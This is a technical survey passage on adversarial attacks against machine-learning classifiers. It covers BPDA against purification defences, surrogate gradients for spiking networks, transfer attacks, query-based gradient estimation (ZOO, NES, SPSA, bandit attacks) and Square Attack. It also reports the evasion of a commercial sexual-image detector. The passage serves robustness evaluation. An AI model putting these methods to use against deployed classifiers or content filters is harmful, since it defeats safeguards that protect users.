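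### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions set in each defence's own paper.

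BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in defeated two of the simpler defences, JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. Other defences rebuilt the image with procedures that were both random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined BPDA with EOT. PixelDefend, whose long computation makes gradients vanish, had a claimed accuracy of 46% at ε = 0.031, which BPDA reduced to 9%.

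The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which uses gradient descent to replace each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Backpropagating through the whole descent gives a poor gradient. Athalye and colleagues first tried a change of variables, searching over the generator's inputs so that every candidate was an image the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left such an image unchanged. This search found adversarial images at 1.46 times the average distance needed to fool the undefended classifier. But the real defence's descent is imperfect, so it changed those images slightly and they no longer fooled the classifier. BPDA did better, though it still left 55% accuracy.

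Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of the two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients. Both defences used adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples.

### Purification defences since then

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are early examples of purification, in which a defence cleans an image before classifying it. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it over many small steps, running a neural network at each one. Every step is differentiable, but ordinary backpropagation must store the intermediate values from all of them, which takes a lot of memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives this memory use as the reason that BPDA attacks treat the whole purifier as the identity. These attacks use the stand-in to save computation,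 even though the derivative exists.

Using BPDA with the identity to save memory makes the attack much weaker. Du and colleagues computed the exact gradient by storing only the image from each purification step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. They attacked three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255, 100 steps and 20 samples per step. Against a continuous-time diffusion purifier, accuracy was 86.08% under BPDA with the identity and 41.76% under the exact gradient. The corresponding figures were 76.47% and 35.48% for a discrete-time diffusion purifier, and 49.80% and 6.08% for one built on an energy-based model, another kind of generative model.

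The identity fails here because two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. Rounding to the nearest 0.25 never moves a number by more than 0.125, but its slope is 0 where the identity's is 1. Small errors can also accumulate over a long computation. If each of the energy-based purifier's 1,500 steps turned the gradient by 0.06 degrees in the same direction, the total turn would be 90 degrees, and a small step along the stand-in's gradient would not raise the loss.

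*NADD* (2026) describes a surrogate process that runs the same diffusion model in fewer, longer steps, and calls it the most precise way to approximate the gradient. The older adjoint method can overstate robustness. The creators of DiffPure, a prominent diffusion purifier, used it and reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83%. Du and colleagues' figure of 41.76% is for the same defence.

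However, an exact gradient isn't always the best one for an attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defences that compress an image and then decompress it before classification. They compared each defence's own gradient with two BPDA stand-ins: the identity, and a neural network trained to imitate the compression. The table gives a classifier's accuracy (%) on ImageNet photographs after ten PGD steps with ε = 4/255.

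| Compression method | No attack | Own gradient | Identity | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 16.43 | 40.00 | 17.98 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

JPEG has no gradient of its own, so its figure comes from a smooth version of the algorithm. The other four are neural networks. Hyperprior looks invulnerable to attacks that use its own gradient because that gradient is useless to the attacker. When Räber and colleagues replaced it with random noise, the accuracy hardly changed. Attacks using either of the two stand-ins broke the defence.

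With HiFiC and CRDR the order is reversed. These models generate realistic detail, such as leaf texture, to replace what compression removed. The imitation network probably learned what the output looks like without learning how the generated detail responds to small changes in the input. Evaluators can't know in advance which gradient will be best, so they have to try several. Ten steps were also too few. In a smaller test on CRDR using its own gradient, raising the steps from 10 to 400 cut accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22%.

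### Smooth versions of a spike

A stand-in can also replace thousands of small components inside one network. In a spiking network, a surrogate gradient replaces the derivative of each neuron's step with a smooth bump centred on the threshold. With u for the neuron's accumulated input (its potential) minus the threshold, one common choice is

g(u) = α / (2·(1 + (π·α·u/2)²)).

The number α sets how sharp the bump is. A sharp bump is closer to the true derivative but shares its main fault, which is being almost zero away from the threshold. At u = 0.5, the value is 0.29 for α = 2 and 0.04 for α = 20. If a gradient passed through five layers and each multiplied it by that value, it would shrink to about 0.002 of its original size with α = 2 and 0.0000001 with α = 20. A flat bump preserves more of the gradient but describes a neuron quite unlike the real one.

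Wang, Zhao and colleagues varied the bump's sharpness during the attack. For every neuron and time step, they kept a running average of the distance between the potential and the threshold, and made the bump sharper where that distance was small. They also adapted the step size. On an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, reusing the bump from training gave an attack success rate of 75.11%. A fixed bump with the best single sharpness gave 84.04%, and the adaptive one gave 88.44%. For a different type of network, built from parallel spiking neurons, the rate rose from 78.62% to 98.56%, so nearly all of that network's apparent robustness came from a badly chosen stand-in.

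Another approach derives the bump from the model itself. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* takes the difference in a neuron's output between two nearby potentials, then averages over many pairs. The result is the slope of a blurred step, whose shape depends on the potentials in the model under attack. This suits an attacker who doesn't have the training bump. But in the 100-step tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, it did worse than the training bump, with a success rate of 68.76% on the CIFAR-10 network. They note that earlier comparisons stopped after ten steps, which favours methods that raise the loss quickly and then stall.

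A weak stand-in may explain other reports of robust spiking networks. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one family of these networks has input gradients with many zero entries, and suggests that this sparsity hinders attacks and contributes to the networks' robustness. Some of these zeros come from the stand-in. The real network's output may still depend on the input values where they occur, so an attack with a different stand-in might succeed.

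For quantised networks, the straight-through rule seems accurate enough at 8 bits. The attacks in *AERIAL* used a software simulation of 8-bit arithmetic, and one version was trained with straight-through gradients. When the researchers ran one of the quantised networks on a low-power device, it was 27.78% accurate on the altered recordings, against 27.58% in simulation. With fewer bits, the rounding steps are larger. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that low-bit quantisation weakens PGD and similar attacks that make small changes to pixels. It reports a much smaller effect on adversarial patches, which alter one region of the image, even when the attacker makes the patch on a 32-bit model. Coarse rounding may erase some small changes, so the weaker PGD results don't by themselves show that inaccurate gradients are the cause.

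### Differentiating through a solver

Some models, such as OTAD, solve an optimization problem for each prediction. Here an attacker may be able to get the exact derivative without opening up the solver, because the solution has to satisfy certain equations, the optimality conditions. Write x for the input, z for the solution and F(z, x) = 0 for the conditions. If x changes a little, z must change in such a way that F stays at zero. This gives

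(∂F/∂z)·(dz/dx) + ∂F/∂x = 0,

which is a set of linear equations for the unknown derivative dz/dx. The attacker runs the solver normally, notes which constraints hold with equality, and solves these equations during the backward pass.

Suppose a solver returns the number z closest to x, subject to z ≤ 1. The optimality condition is z − x + λ = 0, where the multiplier λ measures how far the constraint moves z from x and is zero unless z = 1. For x = 0.7, the constraint is inactive, so z = x and the derivative is 1. For x = 1.3, the constraint holds z at 1, so the derivative is 0. That derivative is correct, but it doesn't show an attacker who needs to lower z that x must first fall below 1.

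The method also requires the solution to change smoothly as the solver's inputs change. A solver that chooses among whole numbers or routes returns the same answer until the inputs change enough for it to jump to another, so the derivative is zero between jumps, as with rounding. The same limit applies to OTAD's choice of neighbours.

### Relaxing discrete inputs

When the model is smooth but its valid inputs are discrete, the stand-in replaces the input. Geisler and colleagues did this for NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations). A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes at least one literal true in every clause.

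Changing a formula can change the right answer, so the researchers allowed only changes whose effect they could prove:

- In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, the attack may add or remove any literals, as long as each clause keeps one that the solution makes true.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, it may delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, because deletion only makes the clauses harder to satisfy.
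- It may also add new clauses to an unsatisfiable formula, because the original ones still contradict each other.

This is stricter than the usual practice with images, where researchers assume that a small enough change leaves the correct class alone.

The attack is a version of PGD with an L0 limit, meaning a limit on the number of changes and not on their size. The budget was usually 5% of the literals in the formula. For a satisfiable formula the attack proceeds as follows:

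1. Give every possible edge between a literal and a clause a change weight, starting at 0. A weight of 0.3 weakens an existing edge to 0.7 or creates a missing one at strength 0.3.
2. Run NeuroSAT on this fractional formula and adjust the weights along the gradient of the loss.
3. Project the weights so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum stays within the budget. Set to zero any weight that would remove a protected literal.
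4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 500 times.
5. Treat the final weights as probabilities and draw 19 sets of discrete changes. Add a twentieth set made of the changes with the largest weights.
6. Run NeuroSAT on all 20 real formulas and keep the one with the highest loss.

The last two steps matter because an attack that succeeds with fractional weights may not correspond to any real input. Suppose the margin is 0.1 − 0.8·a·b, where a and b are the weights of two possible changes and the budget allows only one change. With both weights at 0.5, the margin is −0.10, so the attack appears to have worked. But making either change alone leaves the margin at 0.10, and making both exceeds the budget. Testing real formulas prevents a false claim of success, though it can't recover a good discrete change that the relaxation missed.

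The relaxation worked well against NeuroSAT. On formulas with 10 to 40 variables, it cut accuracy from 89.1% to 50.0%, while random changes of the same size cut it only to 86.4%. Satisfiable formulas were easier to attack than unsatisfiable ones. A single gradient step cut accuracy on satisfiable formulas to 26%, and changing 0.2% of the literals pushed recall (the share of satisfiable formulas that the network recognises) below 50%. Deleting literals fooled the network on about 30% of unsatisfiable formulas. Ten more rounds of training that included altered formulas raised accuracy under attack only from 50.0% to 54.0%.

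Geisler and colleagues also attacked networks for the travelling-salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Their attack adds cities. Visiting a new city Z between neighbours P and Q lengthens the route by the distance from P to Z plus that from Z to Q, minus that from P to Q. If this detour is shorter than the one between any other pair of cities, the new best route is the old one with Z inserted. This is because removing Z from any route through all the cities shortens it by at least the shortest detour, and the remaining route can't be shorter than the old best one.

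City coordinates are continuous, so this attack needs no relaxation, but the detour rule has no simple projection formula. When a city broke the rule, the researchers took up to three gradient steps to reduce the violation, and they left out any city that still broke it.

One network judges whether a route of a given length exists. With five added cities, the attack fooled it in most cases where such a route did exist. Under attack, ConvTSP, which produces a route, returned routes more than 2% longer than the shortest one. The attack on ConvTSP maximized the cross-entropy of its edge probabilities, a stand-in for route length. An attack that targeted route length directly might have led to even longer routes.

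### Attacking a different model

As a last resort, the attacker can train or download a substitute for the entire model, run PGD on it and submit the resulting inputs to the real target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning the same altered inputs fool both models. The method needs no gradient from the target and, if the substitute is a public model, no queries before the final attempt.

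Attacks transfer best when the substitute is closely related to the target. In *AERIAL*, attacks computed on the full-precision network worked almost as well on its 8-bit copies as direct attacks did. Against a copy with half its weights removed, the transferred attacks were 96.3% as effective as direct attacks.

Attacks transfer much less reliably between independently trained models, and the usual tests exaggerate how well they transfer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one undefended image classifier and tested the altered images on three others. With the commonly used limit of ε = 16/255, the best of seven attacks fooled the other classifiers 71.9% of the time on average. With ε = 4/255, the best average was 14.3%, although that attack still fooled the original classifier 96.4% of the time. The larger changes probably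 damage the image enough to confuse many classifiers, whether or not they share a weakness.

A matching architecture didn't help if the training differed. Plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image network, fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Matching the training wasn't enough either. Between adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, PGD transferred 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks on those classifiers succeeded 14.2% to 42.0% of the time.

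An attack computed through one purifier can often fool systems that use another. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a diffusion purifier cut down to three denoising steps as the substitute, and ran PGD through it with five random samples per step. With ε = 4/255, the attacks had an average success rate of 80.4% against systems with eight other purifiers, including simple blurring, JPEG compression and much longer diffusion processes. All the systems used the same classifier after the purifier, and the attacker had a copy of it, which must have helped. But having the classifier wasn't enough, because attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion ones.

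## How can a gradient be estimated from the model's scores?

An attacker who sees only a model's output scores can estimate its gradient by changing the input slightly, running the model again and measuring how much the margin changes. Each pair of queries gives the slope in only one direction, so the attacker has to combine many slopes into an estimate, and the drawback is the number of queries this takes. The attacker then uses the estimate in place of the true gradient in the usual PGD step and projection. This requires neither the weights nor a differentiable stand-in, so it also suits an attacker who has the full code of a non-differentiable model but no good smooth replacement.

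### One input value at a time

The simplest method, called finite differences, changes one input value at a time. Let f be the margin and e_i the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The estimate of the i-th derivative is

(f(x + δ·e_i) − f(x − δ·e_i)) / (2δ),

where δ is the size of the change, or probe. A one-sided version compares f(x + δ·e_i) with f(x) and needs about half as many queries. It is less accurate, because on a smooth function its error shrinks in proportion to δ, while the two-sided error shrinks in proportion to δ².

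Estimating one gradient for an input with d values takes 2d queries. A CIFAR-10 image therefore needs 6,144 queries, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 301,056. Twenty PGD steps on the larger image would take about six million queries.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates only part of the gradient before each step. At each step, the attack picks 128 input values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and immediately updates those values. It minimizes the squared L2 distance from the original image plus a multiple of a margin-based loss. In the original attack, the distance penalty keeps the change small in place of projection onto a perturbation set. The same difference estimates can also be used as the gradient in PGD.

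The attack computes the margin from the logarithms of the class probabilities. A well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, so a small change to the input barely moves the probabilities. Bhagoji, He and colleagues point out in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* that these logarithms equal the network's raw scores plus a constant, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In their tests, δ = 0.01 was enough for the raw-score margin, but cross-entropy needed δ = 1.0.

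ZOO fooled undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on every image tested, but it took 3.43 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.20 minutes for a similar attack with full access to the network. Against Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values, it succeeded on 88.9% of images. Chen and colleagues made this feasible by searching for a 32-by-32-pixel pattern of changes and enlarging it to fit the image, but the limit of 1,500 rounds still allowed up to 384,000 queries per image. Making the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. The pattern grew from 32 to 128 pixels wide during that attack, which failed without the gradual growth.

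### Random directions and smoothing

An attacker can change all the values at once in a random direction, instead of changing one at a time. This works even if f has no derivative, because the attack estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of f.

Let u be a vector of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The smoothed function is the average of f over random points around x:

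f_μ(x) = E f(x + μu).

The number μ sets how far the random points spread, so it plays the same part as δ. Write z = x + μu for a random point and p for its probability density, a bell curve centred on x. Then

f_μ(x) = ∫ f(z)·p(z) dz.

On the right-hand side, x appears only in p, as the centre of the bell curve. Differentiating with respect to x therefore means differentiating p and leaving f alone. Moving the centre of a normal density changes it at the rate p(z)·(z − x)/μ², which equals p(z)·u/μ. This gives

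∇f_μ(x) = E[ f(x + μu)·u ] / μ.

The formula uses values of f but not its derivatives. Even if f is a step function, a decision tree or a program with many branches, f_μ has a gradient everywhere, provided f doesn't grow too fast for the average to exist. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this identity to attack image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

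Applied directly, the formula gives a very noisy estimate. If f(x) is 0.15 and μ is 0.001, every random vector gets a weight of about 150, even if the slopes that matter are around 2. Subtracting f(x) from each value removes most of this noise. It doesn't change the average, because the average of u is zero. Another solution is to query points in opposite pairs:

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [ (f(x + μu_i) − f(x − μu_i)) / (2μ) ] · u_i.

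With n directions, this takes 2n queries, whatever the size of the input.

### Three attacks with the same loop

ZOO's differences, natural evolution strategies (NES) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) can all supply the gradient estimate in one PGD loop. They differ in how they choose the direction v:

```
repeat T times:
    ĝ ← 0
    for i = 1 to n:
        v ← a direction
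        s ← ( f(z + δ·v) − f(z − δ·v) ) / (2δ)
        ĝ ← ĝ + s·v / n
    z ← Proj( z − α · sign(ĝ) )
```

| Method | Direction v | What two queries measure |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | one input value | one derivative |
| NES | random normal vector | slope along a random mixture of all values |
| SPSA | random vector of +1s and −1s | slope when every value moves by δ |

Here f is the margin, so the attack steps against the estimated gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used NES with μ = 0.001 and 50 random points per estimate. For each of 1,000 images, they tried to make Inception-v3 choose a randomly chosen wrong class by changing pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by at most 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Computing two-sided differences for every pixel value would have taken 536,406 queries for one gradient.

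SPSA comes from James Spall's 1992 work on noisy optimization. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues turned it into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) to check whether defences that resisted gradient attacks were really robust. They also tried NES and ZOO, and considered the choice among such methods relatively unimportant.

### How noisy is the estimate?

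If f is roughly linear near x, with true gradient g, each pair of queries measures the slope g·u exactly. The noise comes entirely from having too few directions. Its size follows from a short calculation, with |g| for the length of g:

1. The estimate is the average of n terms of the form (g·u)u. Each term has average g, so the part of the estimate that points along g has average length |g|.
2. The squared length of one term is (g·u)²|u|². Choose axes so that g lies along the first one. The average is then |g|² times the average of u1²·(u1² + … + ud²). For normal draws, u1⁴ averages 3 and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, so the total is (d + 2)|g|².
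3. Two different terms are independent, so the average of their dot product is |g|².
4. Adding n squared lengths and n(n − 1) dot products, then dividing by n², gives an average squared length of |g|²·(n + d + 1)/n for the whole estimate.

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the length along g divided by the total length, or about

√( n / (n + d + 1) ).

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with d = 3,072, 50 directions give a cosine of about 0.13, and reaching 0.5 takes about 1,000. Using 3,072 random directions gives only 0.71, although one-at-a-time differences would recover a linear function's gradient exactly with the same number of queries. Random directions overlap, so their measurements are partly redundant. The vectors of +1s and −1s in SPSA give almost the same result, with n + d − 1 in place of n + d + 1.

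A cosine of 0.13 means that a step lowers the margin 13% as much as a step of the same L2 length along the true gradient. This is still far better than a random direction, whose cosine is typically about 0.02.

If each step uses new random directions, the errors also tend to partly cancel over many steps, while the useful parts of the estimates add up. One hundred steps with 50 directions each use 5,000 directions in total. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the formula would give a cosine of 0.79 for the sum of the 100 estimates.

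Many attacks succeed with much worse alignment. For Inception-v3, a population of 50 gives a cosine of about 0.01 per estimate. The median NES attack used at most 5,775 pairs of queries, and combining them would raise the cosine to only about 0.15. Such weak alignment was enough because changing hundreds of thousands of values in the best way usually lowers an undefended network's margin much more than is needed for the attack to succeed.

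Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how accurate a gradient estimate must be for an attack to work. They took one step of size 0.05 on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the correct sign of the gradient at a random 20% of the positions and random signs elsewhere. The classifier misclassified more than 60% of the altered images.

Errors in the estimated gradient weaken an attack more when the network is robust. Bhagoji and colleagues compared a full set of differences with a rougher estimate that used an eighth as many queries. The rougher estimate lowered the success rate from 100% to 99% against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and from 54.6% to 42.4% against one trained on examples from an iterated gradient attack. An evaluator who gets a weak result from estimated gradients should therefore increase the number of directions before concluding that the model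 is robust.

### Choosing the size of the probe

The rounded version of the worked example shows why the probe size matters. The model rounds each input value to the nearest 0.25, and the attack starts at (0.5, 0.3), where the margin is 0.15. With two inputs, SPSA has only two distinct directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), because reversing a direction gives the same pair of queries. The table shows the average of the estimates from these two directions.

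| δ | Slope along (1, 1) | Slope along (1, −1) | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0.1 | −1.25 | 1.25 | (0, −1.25) |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | (2, −1) |

With δ = 0.01, all four probes round to the same point as the original, so the estimate is zero and the attack can't move. With δ = 0.1, the probes at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4) cross the rounding threshold for x2, where the margin is −0.10. The slope is (−0.10 − 0.15)/0.2 = −1.25 along (1, 1) and 1.25 along (1, −1). The two values for x1 cancel in the average, and the estimate correctly shows that raising x2 lowers the margin and that x1 has no effect.

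PGD steps of 0.03 then move the input to (0.5, 0.39), where the model is wrong, after three steps and 12 queries. The total movement is 0.09, so this attack also succeeds under an L2 limit of 0.1, where the identity stand-in failed. (Under the L∞ limit, the attacker could have stopped at the very first probe, since (0.6, 0.4) is already an adversarial example. With thousands of inputs, a random probe is seldom so lucky.)

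With δ = 0.25, the estimate equals the gradient of the model without rounding. The probes reach far outside the perturbation set, to points where changing x1 does alter the rounded input. Under the L2 limit, the attack therefore puts most of its perturbation into x1 and fails, as it did with the identity stand-in. Probes have to be large enough to reach beyond the flat region around the input, but small enough that the estimate doesn't average out the detail the attack depends on.

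Gaussian smoothing has the same problem, even though the smoothed function always has a gradient. With μ = 0.01, the threshold for x2 lies 7.5 standard deviations away, so only about one probe in 30 trillion would cross it. An estimate from any practical number of probes will almost certainly be zero, even though the exact gradient of f_μ is not.

On smooth models, choosing the probe size is a trade-off between blur and noise. If the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gradient of f_μ differs from it by at most L·μ·√d (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*). A small μ keeps this difference small, but the estimate also divides any noise in the scores by the probe size. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect as a defence. With ZOO's δ of 0.0001, random noise of 0.001 in each value of f adds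 an error of about 7 to each slope.

Rounding the scores has a similar effect to rounding the inputs, because small probes often change the probabilities too little to show after rounding. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded an undefended model's probabilities to two decimal places, the success rate of their attacks dropped to 28% or less. They kept their original attack settings, so they did not measure how well larger probes would have worked.

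### Using fewer queries

The noise formula suggests that an attack can save queries by reducing the number of dimensions or by starting with directions likely to align with the gradient.

Bhagoji and colleagues divided the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into random groups of eight and changed the values in each group together. One pair of queries gives the sum of the eight derivatives, and the attack uses their average for each value in the group. A gradient then takes 768 queries instead of 6,144, and ten steps take 7,680 instead of 61,440. With this rougher estimate, the attack still fooled an ordinary network on 99% of images.

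SPSA succeeded on 88% with the same 7,680 queries. This doesn't show that grouping gives better directions, because for a gradient with no pattern among its entries, 384 groups and 384 random directions give estimates with similar cosines to the true gradient, about 0.35 and 0.33. But the SPSA attack used its queries for nearly 4,000 tiny steps, each based on a single direction, and the researchers found its progress very sensitive to the probe and step sizes.

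They also tried principal components, the patterns along which a collection of images varies most. Computing these requires a data set similar to the one used to train the model. In a single-step attack that tried to produce a chosen wrong class, 400 components succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 19% for random groups. Over ten steps, however, random groups succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 81% for the components. With about 200 queries per image, random groups also fooled a commercial detector of sexual images, run by the company Clarifai, on 95.2% of a sample of 21 images.

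Without prior knowledge of the gradient, it is hard to improve much on NES. Each pair of queries gives one linear equation for the unknown gradient, so a few hundred pairs leave it largely undetermined. The standard solution is least squares, which picks the shortest gradient consistent with the measurements. Ilyas and colleagues proved in *Prior Convictions* that NES does almost as well as least squares when the directions are far fewer than the input values, and that least squares is statistically optimal if the gradient could be anything.

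The gradient of an image classifier is partly predictable. It changes little between successive steps of an NES attack, where the cosine between one gradient and the next was typically about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives, so an attacker can estimate one value for each square tile of pixels. With 6-by-6 tiles, Inception-v3's gradient shrinks from 268,203 values to about 7,500. An estimate from 50 directions then has a cosine of about 0.08 with the tiled gradient, compared with 0.01 with the full gradient when no tiles are used. Some of this gain is lost because the tiled gradient only approximates the true one.

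Their bandit attack uses both regularities. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the result of the choice just made. The attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction u, with one value per tile.
2. Query the model at two points near the current image, one displaced along v + δu and the other along v − δu.
3. If adding u raised the loss more than subtracting it, shift v towards u. Otherwise, shift v away from u.
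4. Take a PGD step along v, project, and keep v for the next round.

The attack can take a step after every two queries because v already contains information from earlier queries. The table gives the results for Inception-v3 with an L∞ limit and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Failures | Mean queries, all its successes | Mean queries, images NES also fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
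| Bandit, keeping v between steps | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, with tiles as well | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images on which both attacks succeeded, the bandit attack, which keeps v, used 30% fewer queries than NES. The mean over all its successes doesn't show this reduction because it includes harder images on which NES failed.

An attacker who has another model for the same task can use its gradient as one of the directions. Suppose that gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's. On a CIFAR-10 image, one pair of queries along it gives a better direction than 50 random pairs, and combining all 51 measurements optimally raises the cosine to about 0.24. Unlike a pure transfer attack, this method checks the direction on the target. If the measured slope has the opposite sign, the attacker moves the opposite way, and if it is close to zero, the attacker has wasted only two queries.

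These priors describe smooth image classifiers. On a model with large flat steps, neighbouring inputs may not have similar effects, and a gradient estimate carried over from one region may be wrong in the next.

### Policy gradients and reused queries

Reinforcement learning uses the same estimator under the name REINFORCE. In that field, a policy is a rule for choosing actions at random, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. REINFORCE weights each action by its reward minus a baseline. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats each probe x + μu as an action and the negative of f as its reward. The average reward is then the negative of f_μ(x), and the usual estimator that subtracts f(x) is REINFORCE with f(x) as the baseline. The derivation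 of NES already differentiated a probability density in the same way, so the paper's main additions are the explicit equivalence and the techniques it suggests.

Their method, ZoAR, borrows two of those techniques. It uses the average of recent scores instead of f(x) as the baseline, and it keeps old probes for later estimates. For d = 3,072, combining the last six batches of 50 directions would raise the cosine from 0.13 to 0.30 if the gradient hadn't changed. But the old probes were taken around earlier points, so they reflect a slightly outdated gradient, and keeping too many can make the estimate worse.

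Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a network for MNIST digits and counted the iterations before the first successful attack. With one step-size rule, the standard estimator took about 6,530 iterations. The new baseline reduced this to 3,260, and using old probes as well reduced it to 1,100, a 5.92-fold improvement overall. With a different rule that already reduced noise, the count fell from 2,330 to 856, a 2.72-fold improvement.

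ZoVH, which Qiu and colleagues presented in 2026, also estimates curvature from the values of f. The matrix of second derivatives of the smoothed function satisfies

∇²f_μ(x) = E[ f(x + μu)·(uuᵀ − I) ] / μ²,

where I is the identity matrix. The same probes can therefore supply both the slope and the curvature, and the method uses the curvature to take shorter steps where the slope changes quickly. On an MNIST network, the standard estimator needed 1,629 iterations on average, ZoAR 538 and ZoVH 403. Without reusing old probes, ZoVH needed 536, so curvature alone brought it only level with ZoAR. In the theory, reuse improves the constants in the convergence bound but not the rate.

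Both attack tests used a small image network with 784 input values, and neither targeted a non-differentiable model. Both also reported iterations, and fewer iterations mean fewer queries only if every method makes the same number of queries per iteration. The bandit attack's gains on ImageNet are older but better evidence of how much an attacker could reduce queries to a large model.

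## How do attacks search without estimating a gradient?

An attack can also search without estimating a gradient, by proposing an altered input, querying the model and keeping the alteration if the margin falls. These methods differ mainly in how they choose the next proposal. Random search samples it using a fixed rule, evolutionary search combines earlier proposals that did well, and model-based search fits a formula to earlier results and queries the input where the formula predicts the lowest margin.

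### Random search

In the rounded version of the worked example, an eighth of the square is adversarial, so an attacker who tries random points needs eight queries on average. An attacker who tries random corners needs only two on average, because the model is wrong at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) and right at the other two corners, (0.4, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2).

Corners are good guesses for larger models too. The best L∞ attack on a linear model ends at one, with every input value moved by the full ε. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, observed that successful attacks on image networks usually end at a corner as well. Their attack therefore tries almost nothing else:

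```
z ← x plus vertical stripes one pixel wide,
    each +ε or −ε at random in each colour channel
best ← margin at z
repeat until best < 0 or the queries run out:
    h ← side of the square, from a shrinking schedule
    pick a random h-by-h square of pixels
    z' ← z
    for each colour channel:
        add +2ε or −2ε, at random, to the whole square in z'
    clip z' to within ε of x, and to legal pixel values
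    if margin at z' < best:  z ← z',  best ← margin at z'
```

Adding or subtracting 2ε and then clipping leaves each value in the square exactly ε above or below the original, unless it reaches the end of the valid range first. Every query therefore uses nearly all of the allowed change. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the first squares cover 5% of the image. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and four more times by query 8,000. On an image 299 pixels wide, each square's side shrinks from 67 pixels to 4.

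Square-shaped changes suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. A filter's output can change most when every pixel under it changes. Changing 36 pixels in a 6-by-6 square completely covers 16 positions of a 3-by-3 filter. Changing them in a 3-by-12 strip covers 10, and changing scattered pixels probably covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square covers the most positions for a given number of pixels.

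Using one sign for the whole square helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, so the effects of changing them together add up instead of cancelling. The table shows how much each choice contributed on an undefended ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Every version fooled the network on all the images.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Mean queries |
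|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | 401 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | 339 |
| Square | Independent | 153 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 73 |

The striped start also matters, since replacing it with random corners raised the mean number of queries from 73 to 91. On another network, VGG-16-BN, the median attack took one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

Square Attack also needed far fewer queries than the best gradient estimates of its time. On Inception-v3 it averaged 197 queries and failed on 0.3% of images, while the bandit attack averaged 957 and failed on 3.4%. (These bandit figures are better than the ones in *Prior Convictions* because Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected an error in the published code.)

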